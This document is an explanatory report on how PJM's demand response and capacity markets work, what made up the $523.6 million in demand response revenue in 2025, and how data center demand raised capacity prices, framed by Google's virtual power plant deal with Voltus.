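# The PJM demand response market behind Google's virtual power plant contract with Voltus

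## How PJM pays customers to use less electricity

On 22 October 2026, Google and the Californian company Voltus announced a virtual power plant of more than 1 gigawatt on the PJM Interconnection grid, which stretches from Illinois to Virginia and New Jersey. Heatmap News' *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026) reported that Google will fund the plant, and Voltus will sign up businesses and households and pay them to take part. Stan's *Google funds a 1GW virtual power plant with Voltus in PJM* (2026) reported that the agreement adds 1,070 megawatts to the 100 megawatts the companies agreed on in June. A virtual power plant's output is mostly electricity that customers don't use, or take from their own batteries, when the grid is short of power.

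PJM has long had a market for demand response, which means paying electricity customers to use less from the grid when the operator asks or when prices are high. Howland (2026), in *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*, put demand response revenue in PJM at $523.6 million for 2025.

### Energy and capacity

PJM is the largest grid operator in the United States by electricity demand. It directs the high-voltage network and runs the wholesale power markets in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, a region of 67 million people, according to PJM (2025). PJM has no retail customers; utilities and retailers buy power in its markets and resell it to homes, shops and factories. The industry calls these buyers load-serving entities ("load" means electricity demand).

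Load-serving entities pay for both energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity customers use, measured in megawatt-hours. A factory that draws 2 megawatts for three hours uses 6 megawatt-hours. Capacity is a commitment, measured in megawatts, to be available when the grid is short of power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power markets, explains in *Understanding Wholesale Capacity Markets* that a capacity market pays for the ability to produce power when needed, not for the power itself. A plant can therefore meet its commitment and earn capacity payments all year even if it runs for only twenty hours.

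PJM pays for capacity separately from energy because demand is uneven. Average hourly load in PJM in 2025 was about 92.6 gigawatts, according to the *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), the annual review by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. *Google plans big virtual power plant in energy-strapped PJM grid* (St. John, 2026) reports a recent peak of 162.6 gigawatts. The region therefore needs about 70 gigawatts of supply, plus a reserve, beyond what it uses in an average hour. The plants needed only at the highest peaks run so rarely that their energy sales cannot cover the cost of building and maintaining them. Economists call this gap "missing money", and the Congressional Research Service's *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025) gives it as one rationale for running a capacity market alongside the energy market. PJM's *Capacity Market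 (RPM)* compares the capacity market to an insurance policy.

PJM buys capacity through an auction for a delivery year, the twelve months from 1 June to 31 May. It estimates how many megawatts the region will need when demand is highest, then adds a reserve margin intended to limit outages to no more than one in ten years. Sellers offer megawatts at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every accepted seller receives the same clearing price. The auction is meant to take place three years ahead to give developers time to build, but recent delays have shortened that interval.

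Capacity made up about 7% of the wholesale cost of power in 2024, by PJM's figures, compared with 59% for energy. In 2025, capacity's share was 15.8%, according to Monitoring Analytics, because the auction price had risen steeply.

### Why a promise to use less can replace a power plant

Production and consumption on a grid have to match at every moment. If customers want 160 gigawatts on a hot afternoon and the available plants can produce only 159, PJM can close the gap by finding another gigawatt of generation or customers willing to use a gigawatt less. The industry's nickname for the second option is the "negawatt", according to the Congressional Research Service.

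Paying customers to use less electricity can also be much cheaper than building a power plant. A new plant costs the same to build whether it runs for ten hours a year or five thousand, whereas a factory that pauses a production line for an afternoon loses an afternoon's production. Paying for the pause is often cheaper when the extra power is needed only a few times a year.

The substitution works only if the cut comes when PJM needs it and would not have happened anyway. In a guide for electricity customers, PJM gives the example of a company that closes for a holiday. The company uses less electricity, but in most situations that does not count as demand response, because PJM would be paying for nothing. PJM holds the customers it pays to much the same standard as power plants. In the guide, it describes their commitments as "similar to a generator" and says it fully expects customers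 to perform, because there may be brownouts or rolling blackouts if they don't.

Reducing electricity use during shortages replaces generating capacity but saves very little energy. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses about 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. If other customers promise to cut their use by 100 megawatts during shortages, the grid can get through those hours without an extra plant for the data center. In all other hours, the data center adds to the electricity that power plants must generate.

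### From the factory to PJM and back

A food factory that draws 5 megawatts on a summer afternoon could run on 3 for a few hours by pausing some machinery. It can sell that 2-megawatt reduction, but not directly to PJM, because PJM does not deal with electricity consumers.

The factory signs instead with an aggregator, a company that enrols customers and sells their reductions to PJM, which calls it a curtailment service provider. Voltus is one, and local utilities and energy services companies can be too. PJM's *Load Management Report 2024/2025* (2025) counts over thirty aggregators, with more than 2 million customers between them. The aggregator works out what the factory can switch off and sets up the necessary equipment and procedures. It then adds the factory's 2 megawatts to its other customers' reductions, registers them all with PJM and offers the total in the capacity auction. If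 PJM accepts the offer, the aggregator owes PJM those megawatts for the delivery year.

When PJM expects a shortage, it notifies the aggregators, and they notify their customers. Customers have 30 minutes to finish reducing their electricity use, unless PJM has granted an exception that allows 60 or 120 minutes. A factory might pause its machines, while a supermarket might dim its lights and run its air conditioning less. Afterwards, the aggregator sends PJM data showing how much electricity each site used.

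If the cut falls short, PJM penalizes the aggregator, which it holds fully responsible for performance. The aggregator's contract with the factory determines how much it can then recover from the factory. Managing this risk is a large part of an aggregator's role. A single factory would miss its commitment if a valve broke when PJM called for a cut, but across several hundred sites, one customer's extra reduction can make up for another's shortfall.

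PJM pays capacity revenue to the aggregator, which shares it with the factory. The revenue is the auction price multiplied by the megawatts and the number of days. At a hypothetical price of $100 per megawatt per day, the factory's 2 megawatts would earn $73,000 over a delivery year, before the discount PJM applies when it converts a customer's megawatts into capacity. PJM's *Demand Response* (2026) calls the split between the aggregator and the customer "a matter of private agreement", so PJM's accounts do not show how much of the money customers get. If the aggregator kept 30%, the factory would receive $51,100.

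PJM mostly pays customers to stand ready to use less electricity, and it makes these capacity payments even if it never calls on them to cut their use. Nearly all customers with a capacity commitment can also collect a payment for the energy they save during an event or a test. In the 2024/25 delivery year, PJM's capacity payments for demand response came to about $116 million, while energy payments for the tests and the year's only event, which was small and local, totaled less than $700,000.

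PJM also runs a program called economic demand response, which has no standing commitment. The aggregator offers a reduction in electricity use in the energy market at a price. If the offer is cheaper than the marginal power plant, PJM accepts it and dispatches the customer much as it would a generator. Customers with fast controls can also sell reserves, some of which require a cut within ten minutes. A customer may take part in both the capacity and economic programs, though most of the activity is in the capacity market.

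### Who pays

PJM runs the auction and handles the payments, but the money comes from the load-serving entities. Each must pay for enough capacity to meet its customers' expected demand plus the reserve margin. The auction price applies to all of that capacity, whether the seller was a gas plant or a group of supermarkets. The load-serving entities recover the cost through their customers' electricity bills, usually after a delay and under rules that state regulators oversee.

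Wholesale power in PJM cost a total of $82.67 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics. Capacity made up 15.8% of that, or about $13. At that average rate, a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay roughly $130 for capacity, and a small part of that goes to customers who have promised to cut their electricity use.

The food factory pays for capacity in its own electricity bill, like everyone else, and gets some money back through the aggregator. Its neighbour that never enrolled also pays for capacity but gets no money back. The neighbour still gains something if the factory's 2 megawatts were offered at a lower price than the next offer in the auction, because they displace a more expensive seller and may lower the price everyone pays. It loses if the factory fails to deliver the 2 megawatts in a shortage, because it paid for protection it didn't get. PJM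 distributes the penalties for failed tests among the load-serving entities, which provides some compensation but is of little use during a blackout.

Under Google's arrangement, which Voltus calls "bring your own capacity", a company that needs power for data centers finances the reductions, and Voltus delivers the resulting capacity directly to the load-serving entity, as Latitude Media's *Google is Voltus' first bring your own capacity customer* described in June. The supermarket or factory that cuts its use would notice little difference, because it still signs with an aggregator, waits for a signal and receives a payment or a credit on its bill.

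### Demand response and virtual power plants

Press coverage of the Google agreement uses "demand response", "distributed energy resources" and "virtual power plant" interchangeably, but the terms only overlap in meaning. Distributed energy resources are small pieces of equipment at customers' sites, such as batteries, thermostats, generators and flexible machinery. Demand response is the service of reducing electricity use when asked. Distributed energy resources can provide it, and so can a plant manager who takes a phone call and switches machines off by hand. A virtual power plant uses software to control many distributed energy resources together, so that the grid operator can treat them as one resource.

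The software mainly makes it practical to use many small devices. If a smart thermostat saves 1 kilowatt, saving a megawatt takes a thousand houses, too many to telephone in half an hour. According to an account of Google's June agreement published by the American Public Power Association, the system adjusts thousands of devices at once, discharging batteries and slightly changing thermostat settings. A business that charges a battery overnight and runs on it through the peak relieves the grid without turning anything off, so it can do this more often and with less complaint than a factory that has to stop work. Heatmap News accordingly defines virtual power plants as able to cut, shift or supply electricity. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that North America has roughly 2,000 of them, totaling 37.5 gigawatts, or an average of under 20 megawatts each.

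For PJM, stopping a machine is much the same as having a battery take over part of a building's supply. If a site draws 2 megawatts less, it relieves the grid by 2 megawatts either way, and the aggregator can sell either reduction as demand response. There is a physical difference only when a site sends power out to the grid, because no customer can reduce its use below zero.

Cooter (2026) argues in *Google will pay you to use less power* that Google's virtual power plant amounts to paying people to turn off their appliances so that others can have the electricity. That is a fair description of thermostats and factory lines, and it is what demand response has always been. It fits batteries less well, since they add new equipment. The line between demand response and virtual power plants is also loose in Voltus's own business. The company has sold demand response for nearly a decade, and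 St. John's figure of more than 9 gigawatts under its management combines the two.

### The legal footing

For some years, it was unclear whether FERC could set the terms of these payments. The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over wholesale electricity sales and leaves retail sales to the states. A factory that agrees not to buy power is declining a retail purchase, but the payment comes from a wholesale market. In 2011, FERC issued Order No. 745, which required market operators, in specified circumstances, to pay the same price for conserving energy as for producing it, according to a summary by the Environmental Law Reporter. Power producers sued through their trade association, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the order.

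The producers also objected to the size of the payment. Suppose the wholesale price is 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and the factory's retail rate is 10 cents. A generator receives 20 cents for producing a kilowatt-hour, while the factory receives 20 cents for not using one and also saves the 10 cents it would have paid its utility. Critics of the order thought the payment should be 10 cents, so that the factory's total gain would match the generator's revenue.

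The Supreme Court rejected both objections by six votes to two on 25 January 2016, in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Electric Power Supply Association* (577 U.S. 260), with Justice Kagan writing the opinion. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, the Court held that FERC may regulate what wholesale market operators pay for demand response because the practice directly affects wholesale rates. The Court also found that FERC's choice of price was not arbitrary. PJM's rules apply the "specified circumstances" as a monthly threshold. Economic demand response earns the energy price only when that price is high enough that the resulting fall in wholesale prices saves buyers more than the payments cost them.

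## What the $523.6 million in 2025 revenue consisted of

The $523.6 million figure, which Howland reported alongside the Google contract, comes from the annual review that Monitoring Analytics published on 12 March 2026. It covers demand response in all of PJM's markets over the calendar year. Revenue rose by $369.9 million, or 240.6%, from $153.7 million in 2024, so the 2025 total was about 3.4 times the 2024 total.

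The money came from four services:

| Service | What PJM pays customers for | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) | Increase | Share of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Standing ready to cut use in a shortage, and cutting it when called | 116.6 | 460.3 | 294.6% | 87.9% |
| Economic | Cutting use in hours when the energy price makes it worthwhile | 12.1 | 24.1 | 98.8% | 4.6% |
| Synchronized reserve | Standing by to cut use within minutes if a power plant or line fails | 11.0 | 19.4 | 76.3% | 3.7% |
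| Regulation | Continually adjusting use up and down to follow a signal from PJM | 14.0 | 19.8 | 42.2% | 3.8% |
| Total | | 153.7 | 523.6 | 240.6% | 100% |

The monitor downloaded the underlying payment data on 13 January 2026, so later billing corrections may change the figures slightly. Emergency demand response accounted for 93% of the increase. Even after the increase, demand response revenue equaled less than 1% of the $67 billion cost of wholesale power in PJM in 2025.

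### Two meanings of "emergency"

In the monitor's revenue figures, "emergency" covers all demand response with a capacity commitment. PJM's operators call that whole group "load management". PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2025) applies "emergency" only to generators on the customer's side of the meter whose permits don't let them run until there is a level 2 energy emergency alert, a formal declaration that the grid is short of power. The rest of the group, including paused machines, dimmed lights and batteries, is "pre-emergency".

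The restriction on generators comes from air pollution law. A federal rule once let certain engines run for up to 100 hours for emergency demand response programs. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down that exemption in May 2015, according to Monitoring Analytics (2017), but engines may still run in a declared emergency. A factory that relies on an old diesel generator may therefore be an emergency resource, while one that stops its machines is a pre-emergency resource, and the monitor's 87.9% includes both.

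The customers PJM called on in June and July 2025 were all pre-emergency resources. That summer it called on emergency resources only on 11 August, in the Baltimore area, for two and a half hours at most. The label "emergency" can therefore mislead readers into thinking that PJM paid most of the money for help in declared emergencies.

The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, uses both "emergency" and "pre-emergency" for the same demand response. In its April slides, titled *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), one table attributes $0.67 per megawatt-hour of the 2025 energy price to "emergency" demand response, and the next attributes the same $0.67 to "pre-emergency" demand response. Since 2020, the monitor has recommended that PJM register all these customers as pre-emergency and close the emergency program, but PJM has not done so.

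### Capacity payments

The $460.3 million in emergency revenue combines capacity and energy payments. A table of wholesale costs in the April slides lists energy payments of $61 million in 2025 and zero, to the nearest million, in 2024. Subtracting the $61 million leaves about $399 million in capacity payments for 2025, which is 87% of the emergency revenue and 76% of all demand response revenue.

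Most of the capacity money came in the second half of the year, because a new delivery year began on 1 June 2025 and the average capacity price across PJM rose from $45.57 to $296.98 per megawatt per day. The increase was mainly due to growing demand from data centers. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), capacity cost buyers $4.16 for each megawatt-hour of electricity used in May and $18.12 in June.

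PJM paid demand response providers about $116 million for capacity in the 2024/25 delivery year. At that rate, they would have earned about $48 million in the first five months of 2025, leaving about $350 million for the last seven. Daily capacity revenue thus rose from about $0.3 million to about $1.6 million.

The reductions that aggregators registered rose 22%, from 7,215 megawatts for 2024/25 (PJM, *Load Management Performance Report*) to 8,821 megawatts for 2025/26 (McAnany, 2026, *2026 Demand Response Operations Markets Activity Report*, PJM). That increase is too small to explain the 3.4-fold rise in capacity payments.

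Demand response revenue grew because capacity of every kind became more expensive. Buyers in PJM spent $2.8 billion on capacity in 2024 and $10.6 billion in 2025. Demand response's share of that spending was about 4% in both years and slightly lower in 2025, so it did not take market share from power plants.

### Payments for cuts during events

Nearly all of the $61 million in energy payments was for reductions on five days. *Summer 2025 Demand Response Performance* (Monitoring Analytics, 2025) reports that PJM paid $34.7 million for 23–25 June and $23.7 million for 28–29 July. Buyers were charged mostly in September and October, because aggregators have 60 days after an event to submit their data.

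The payments covered about 52,800 megawatt-hours of saved energy, or roughly $1,100 per megawatt-hour. PJM's average energy price in 2025 was $50.73 per megawatt-hour. Prices were higher during the events, but the gap exists mainly because customers with a capacity commitment can set a minimum price for the energy they save, known as a strike price, of up to $1,849 per megawatt-hour. If the market price is lower, PJM pays the market price plus a "make-whole" payment that covers the difference and any shutdown costs.

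On the two July days, the average strike price was $1,119 and the average market price was $197. Payments at the market price came to $4.2 million, and make-whole payments came to $19.5 million. In June, when the market price was higher, the two amounts were nearly equal. Over the five days, make-whole payments made up 62% of the total.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, wants PJM to abolish strike prices. Generators have to justify the cost of energy they offer at more than $1,000 per megawatt-hour, but demand response customers do not have to justify their strike prices. The monitor would pay these customers the market price, minus the generation charge they avoid on their retail bill. Even without that deduction, the June and July payments would have been about $22 million instead of $58 million if customers had cut their use by the same amount.

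A factory can lose far more than the market price of electricity when it stops work, which is the best argument for a strike price. But the factory already receives a capacity payment for agreeing to stop, and it could account for those expected losses when deciding how much capacity to sell and at what price.

Companies that buy power in the real-time energy market cover these payments in proportion to their net purchases, through a charge on top of the energy price called "uplift". Strike prices can also raise the energy price itself, because PJM lets demand response set the market price when it is the most expensive resource in use. The $0.67 in the monitor's April slides is its estimate of this effect, which accounted for 4% of the increase in the average energy price in 2025.

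### Economic demand response and the net benefits test

Economic demand response, which has no standing payment, earned $24.1 million, about a twentieth of capacity revenue. McAnany counts 3,016 megawatts registered in the program for 2025/26, about a third of the amount with a capacity commitment, although customers may offer much less. If PJM calls on a customer under the economic and capacity programs at once, the capacity rules apply.

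The revenue doubled while the average energy price rose by 50.4%, so the price increase explains about half of the growth. The rest came from larger reductions, or from reductions in hours when prices rose by more than the average.

PJM sets the monthly price threshold for these payments with the "net benefits test", which is meant to protect the buyers who pay for the reductions. A reduction lowers the wholesale price these buyers pay, but paying for it adds to their costs.

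For example, suppose buyers want 100,000 megawatt-hours in an hour and customers offer to cut 1,000 of them. On a mild day, many plants with similar costs are available, so the reduction might lower the price only from $40.00 to $39.80 per megawatt-hour. The buyers of the remaining 99,000 megawatt-hours would save $19,800 and pay $39,800 for the reduction, so they would lose money. On a hot afternoon, when the next plant is much more expensive, the same reduction might lower the price from $200 to $190. The buyers would then save $990,000 and pay $190,000.

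More generally, suppose demand is *Q* and the price is *P*, and a reduction of *q* lowers the price by *d*. The remaining buyers save *d*(*Q* − *q*) and pay (*P* − *d*)*q* for the reduction. They save more than they pay when *d*/*P* is greater than *q*/*Q*, that is, when the price falls by a larger percentage than demand. This tends to happen at high prices, when each additional plant costs much more than the last. That is why the test sets a minimum price.

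The bill goes to exporters and to the load-serving entities in each zone where the price is at or above the threshold in that hour.

Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, wants to abolish the test and calls the need for it "an illustration of the illogical approach" behind paying the full energy price. It argues that lower market prices are the wrong measure of benefit, because much of what buyers save when prices fall is money that generators no longer receive. In its view, the real benefit is that customers can choose not to use electricity that costs more than it is worth to them, and they could make that choice without a test if they faced the market price.

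Paying customers the full wholesale price to cut their electricity use distorts their decisions, because they also save on their retail bills. If the wholesale price is 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and the retail generation charge is 10 cents, a factory gains 30 cents for each kilowatt-hour it does not use. It would stop work worth 25 cents per kilowatt-hour to it, even though the electricity costs only 20 cents to supply. If PJM subtracted the generation charge from the payment, the factory would stop only work worth less than the 20 cents.

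If retail rates are fixed, the monitor has the stronger economic argument against paying the full price. The case for paying it is that a megawatt-hour saved balances the grid as well as one produced, which is true, and that a generator would receive the full price. If a customer's retail rate already follows the wholesale price, subtracting the generation charge leaves little or nothing to pay the customer, which is consistent with the monitor's view that such a customer needs no program.

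The Supreme Court's 2016 decision addressed FERC's jurisdiction and found that its choice of price was not arbitrary, but did not settle whether that price was the best one economically. Monitoring Analytics wrote the following year that the Court had dealt with jurisdiction and not with the merits of FERC's approach, which slightly understates the ruling. FERC remains free to choose another price. PJM still uses the test and has published results up to July 2026.

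### Reserves and regulation

Demand response earned another $39.2 million from synchronized reserve and regulation. Revenue rose in both markets because PJM spent more on each service as a whole. Its spending on synchronized reserves doubled from $75 million to $151 million, and demand response revenue equaled about 13% of the 2025 total. Spending on regulation rose from $182 million to $309 million, and demand response revenue equaled about 6% of the 2025 total. Both percentages were lower than in 2024.

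A software error caused part of the increase in regulation revenue. PJM introduced a new design for the regulation market on 1 October 2025, and until 23 October its software for selecting resources mistakenly treated some plants as unable to continue from one half-hour to the next. The software frequently dropped coal and gas plants after a single half-hour, which reduced supply and raised prices. According to Monitoring Analytics, the daily price averaged $166 per megawatt before PJM fixed the error and $77 for the rest of the month. PJM's payments for regulation in October were about three times the average of the previous nine months, and any customers providing the service while prices were high also earned more.

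### Revenue since 2008

The 2025 total was almost certainly not a record. The scale on the monitor's chart of demand response revenue since 2008 runs to $900 million, much higher than a peak of $523.6 million would require. PJM (2023) used the same scale for its revenue chart in December 2023, before the recent increase, which suggests that revenue was much higher in at least one earlier year.

Capacity prices reached a record in June 2025. The previous high since the current capacity market began in 2007 was $172.71 per megawatt per day, in the 2010/11 delivery year. But a lower price applied for the first five months of 2025, so the calendar-year average was about $193, only 12% above the previous high. Participation in demand response grew substantially until 2011/12 and then declined, according to PJM. With more megawatts at a somewhat lower price, demand response could easily have earned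 more than $523.6 million in an earlier year.

Much of the 240% increase also comes from measuring against 2024, when capacity prices were unusually low. The average capacity price was above $100 in every delivery year from 2013/14 to 2021/22. It then fell to $42.01 in 2023/24 and $45.57 in 2024/25. These were the two lowest prices since 2007, and they determined revenue in 2024.

Revenue in 2026 may come closer to the earlier peak because the higher prices apply to all twelve months. At the pace of June to December 2025, capacity payments alone would total about $600 million a year.

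## Why the price of capacity rose and what a megawatt earns

Demand response revenue jumped in 2025 because of a single auction. In July 2024, PJM bought capacity for the 2025/26 delivery year, and the price for most of the region was $269.92 per megawatt per day, up from $28.92 in the previous auction. In the three auctions since, it has been at least $325.

### How the auction sets the price

PJM calls its main capacity auction the base residual auction. In the most recent one, for 2028/29, it forecast peak demand of about 166,000 megawatts, going by the figures in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), and wanted a 20% reserve margin on top. But it counts capacity in accredited megawatts, discounting each resource's nominal megawatts according to how much it expects the resource to contribute in a shortage. The discount averages more than a fifth, so the requirement came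 to 156,013 accredited megawatts, less than the forecast peak even with the reserve included.

PJM may buy more or less than that amount, depending on the price. It uses a sloping demand curve, which sets a high price per megawatt when capacity is short and a lower one as a surplus builds up. The height of the curve depends on the estimated cost of building a gas-fired turbine. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and stops when the next one costs more than the curve allows. If it finds that a few large sellers could control the outcome, as it did for 2028/29, it limits offers from owners of existing power plants to a level approved in advance.

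Suppose the curve is at $300 for 150,000 megawatts and falls by $5 for every extra 100 megawatts. Sellers offer 149,000 megawatts at $100 or less, another 2,000 at $200 and another 2,000 at $280. PJM accepts the first 151,000 megawatts and pays $250 for each, the height of the curve at that point. It rejects the $280 offers because they are above that price.

If new data centers raise the requirement by 1,000 megawatts, the curve moves to the right. PJM then accepts 400 megawatts of the $280 offers, and every seller receives $280. The requirement has risen by 0.7% and the total cost by 12%.

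A small increase in demand has this effect only when few cheap offers are left, as happened in the July 2024 auction for 2025/26. PJM left 1,020 megawatts of offers from power plants and demand response unused in that auction, down from 8,530 in the auction for 2024/25.

Prices can also differ within the region. PJM sets a separate requirement for each of several areas, along with a limit on how much capacity the area can import over the transmission network. If an area can't import enough cheap capacity, PJM buys more expensive capacity inside it, and all sellers there earn a "locational price adder" on top of the regional price. According to PJM's *2024/2025 RPM Base Residual Auction Results*, five areas had adders that year, including one around Baltimore. Such differences help explain why the average prices for 2024/25 and 2025/26, $45.57 and $296.98, were higher than the regional prices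 of $28.92 and $269.92. No area had an adder in the last two auctions, because the whole region was short of capacity and the price reached its maximum everywhere.

### The price cap and floor

After the price jumped to $269.92, PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed on a maximum of about $325 and a minimum of about $175. These limits first applied to the 2026/27 auction and were due to expire before the 2028/29 auction. The American Public Power Association reported that PJM has since extended them to four auctions, in coordination with FERC and the governors of all 13 states. They should therefore also apply to 2029/30.

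All three auctions held under the agreement cleared at the cap, so the small differences between their prices come from how PJM calculates the cap, not from supply and demand. PJM divides a fixed $256.75 per nominal megawatt by the share of a reference gas plant's capacity that it accredits. That share is 78% for 2026/27, 77% for 2027/28 and 79% for 2028/29, which gives caps of $329.17, $333.44 and $325.00. Power Magazine attributes the latest 2.5% fall to this calculation rather than to any easing of the shortage.

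PJM also simulated the auctions without the limits. The regional price would have been $388.57 for 2026/27, $529.80 for 2027/28 and $554.72 for 2028/29. In the Chicago area, it would have reached $776.69 in 2028/29.

In the 2028/29 simulation, removing the price cap cost buyers an extra $13.3 billion and added only 77 megawatts of capacity. The simulation may understate the cap's effect on supply because it reuses the offers that sellers made with the cap in place, and PJM warns that a cap can reduce investment and therefore supply. The actual auction brought in only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades, and PJM ended up 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement. It is hard to know how much more developers would have built for a higher price, because PJM held the auction only 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years.

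### What one megawatt earns

One accredited megawatt earns $120,147 over the 365 days of the 2026/27 delivery year, at $329.17 per day, before the aggregator takes its share. If the aggregator kept 30%, the customer would receive about $84,000. Two years earlier, the same megawatt earned about $10,600, and the customer's share would have been about $7,400.

The table shows the regional price in each base auction and how much demand response PJM bought. The last column is the product of the two, excluding local price adders.

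| Delivery year | Price ($ per megawatt per day) | Annual earnings of one accredited megawatt | Demand response offered (nominal megawatts) | Demand response bought (accredited megawatts) | Annual value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 34.13 | $12,500 | 9,282 | 8,096 | 101 |
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | $10,600 | 9,321 | 7,993 | 84 |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | $98,500 | 8,010 | 6,065 | 597 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | $120,100 | 8,020 | 5,531 | 665 |
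| 2027/28 | 333.44 | $122,000 | 7,938 | 7,299 | 891 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | $118,600 | 7,714 | 7,017 | 832 |

Accredited figures from before 2025/26 can't be compared with later ones because PJM changed how it converts customers' nominal megawatts into capacity that year. The conversion used to increase the number of megawatts and now reduces it, so the fall from 7,993 to 6,065 does not mean that a quarter of the customers left.

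The price floor matters to aggregators even though no auction has cleared near it. At the floor of $175 per day, an accredited megawatt would earn about $63,900 a year, six times as much as in 2024/25. An aggregator deciding whether to install controls at a factory can count on at least that much per accredited megawatt for the years the floor covers, provided the factory performs.

### Higher prices or more customers?

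Calendar year 2025 had 151 days at the 2024/25 price and 214 days at the 2025/26 price. By the table's figures, demand response earned about $35 million for capacity in the first period and $350 million in the second. The total of $385 million is close to the roughly $399 million that PJM paid, so the base auction is a good enough guide to actual payments.

If the price had stayed at $28.92 and only the accredited megawatts had changed, the last seven months would have brought in $38 million. If only the price had changed, those months would have brought in $462 million. The higher price therefore accounts for more than the whole increase, and the drop in accredited megawatts offset part of its effect.

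Because PJM changed its conversion, that test is a little unfair to the aggregators, who did register 22% more megawatts. But at the 2024/25 payment rate, those extra megawatts would have added only about $15 million over the last seven months of 2025. The actual increase was about $280 million, so extra customers could explain roughly a twentieth of it.

### Revenue in 2026 and after

In 2026, a megawatt of demand response earns $269.92 a day for the first five months and $329.17 a day for the last seven. Multiplying those prices by the megawatts PJM bought gives about $637 million in capacity payments, 65% more than the same calculation gives for 2025. If revenue from economic demand response, reserves and regulation stays at its 2025 level, the total will be about $700 million, a third higher than the $523.6 million that drew attention to the market.

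Payments for reducing demand during events would be extra, but they are harder to predict. Monitoring Analytics put them at only $2 million for January to July 2026, though most charges for summer events arrive in the autumn.

The monitor also found that capacity cost 138.5% more per megawatt-hour of electricity used in January to July 2026 than a year earlier. The increase is so large because five of the seven months in 2025 were still at the old, lower price. In July, when both years were at the new level, the increase was 11%, from $16.30 to $18.09 per megawatt-hour.

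Capacity payments should keep growing, to about $800 million in 2027 and $860 million in 2028, this time because PJM will credit about the same customers with more capacity. Between 2026/27 and 2027/28, the price rises by 1% and the nominal megawatts offered fall by 1%, but the accredited megawatts rise by 32%. From June 2027, customers must be available at any hour of the day, and PA Environment Daily (2026) reported that this change raised the capacity value of demand response.

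### How much of the price comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics estimates the effect of data centers by removing their demand from PJM's forecast, recalculating the auction's price and quantity, and comparing them with the actual results. For 2026/27, it identified 11,993 megawatts of data center demand, of which 7,892 were growth beyond the demand already built into the forecast. Including all the data center demand raised auction revenue by $7.3 billion, or 82%, to $16.1 billion, Utility Dive reported.

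An 82% increase means that data centers account for 45% of the final cost, and the monitor expresses its later estimates as this kind of share. Data center demand equaled only about 9% of the capacity PJM bought, but it raised the price of every megawatt, as in the example above.

| Delivery year | Cost of the auction ($ billion) | Part due to data centers ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 63% |
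| 2026/27 | 16.1 | 7.3 | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Total | 63.6 | 29.4 | 46% |

The totals and the latest estimate come from Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). These are auction values, and customers as a whole pay less because some utilities own power plants or have fixed-price contracts.

Data centers' share has fallen even though the monitor found more than twice as much data center demand in the 2027/28 forecast (17,071 megawatts) as in the one for 2025/26 (7,927). The cap is the likely explanation, because once the price reaches it, more data centers deepen the shortage without raising the price. In 2025, the monitor expected their effect to increase sharply in the 2028/29 auction, when the cap was due to expire, but the extension of the cap prevented that.

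PJM puts less of the blame on data centers. Its *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026) attributes the shortage to a surge in data center demand combined with problems in global supply chains. *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026), published on the New Jersey government's website, adds that investors are wary of building because they don't know how many data centers will come or how PJM will change its rules. An industry press release carried by pv magazine USA points to an older cause, "years of artificially low prices that discouraged development".

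These explanations are compatible with the monitor's estimate. They explain why supply failed to keep up, while the monitor estimated what the bill would have been with less demand and the same offers. Removing 12,000 megawatts of air conditioning from the forecast would lower the price just as much, but the monitor singles out data centers because they account for almost all the recent growth. It accepts that the market might have become tight without them, but argues, in a passage quoted by RTO Insider, that this would have happened slowly enough for suppliers to respond. That seems right for a ninefold price rise in one auction, although the estimate is less reliable for later years, when developers would have had more time to react to a different price.

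A more serious problem is that much of the demand does not exist yet. About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 relates to data centers that had not been built when the monitor made its estimate, according to Utility Dive. PJM depends on utilities' forecasts, and a developer may approach several utilities about the same project. In October 2025, PJM's staff proposed that utilities ask about duplicates and that large customers post financial security for the capacity they plan to buy. If some of the expected data centers never open, other customers will have paid prices raised partly by demand that never appeared.

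### What this means for demand response

Data centers have made demand response from other customers much more valuable. Without data centers' demand, the 2026/27 auction would have cost about $8.9 billion instead of $16.1 billion. That implies a price of roughly $180 to $200 per megawatt per day, depending on how much less capacity PJM would have bought. At that price, an accredited megawatt of demand response would earn $66,000 to $72,000 a year instead of $120,000. Across all the demand response in that auction, the difference is between $270 million and $300 million a year.

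A factory that sells reductions earns more from higher capacity prices, but it also pays more for the capacity it uses. Peter Cavan of the energy company Unison Energy estimates that the monthly capacity charge for a 10-megawatt industrial customer will rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028, according to Utility Dive. Selling a few megawatts of reductions may only offset part of that increase.

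So far, high prices in the base auctions have not attracted the extra supply that should lower them, and prices have not fallen. Aggregators offered 7,714 nominal megawatts for 2028/29, about 300 fewer than for 2025/26, although the price was a fifth higher. The timing may discourage them, because they have to commit almost two years ahead to reductions from customers they may not have signed yet.

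At present, even a large addition of demand response would barely affect the price of capacity. If aggregators had offered another 1,070 accredited megawatts, the size of Google's October agreement with Voltus, for 2028/29, PJM would still have been more than 5,700 megawatts short. The extra megawatts would have made blackouts less likely, but the price would almost certainly have stayed at the cap.

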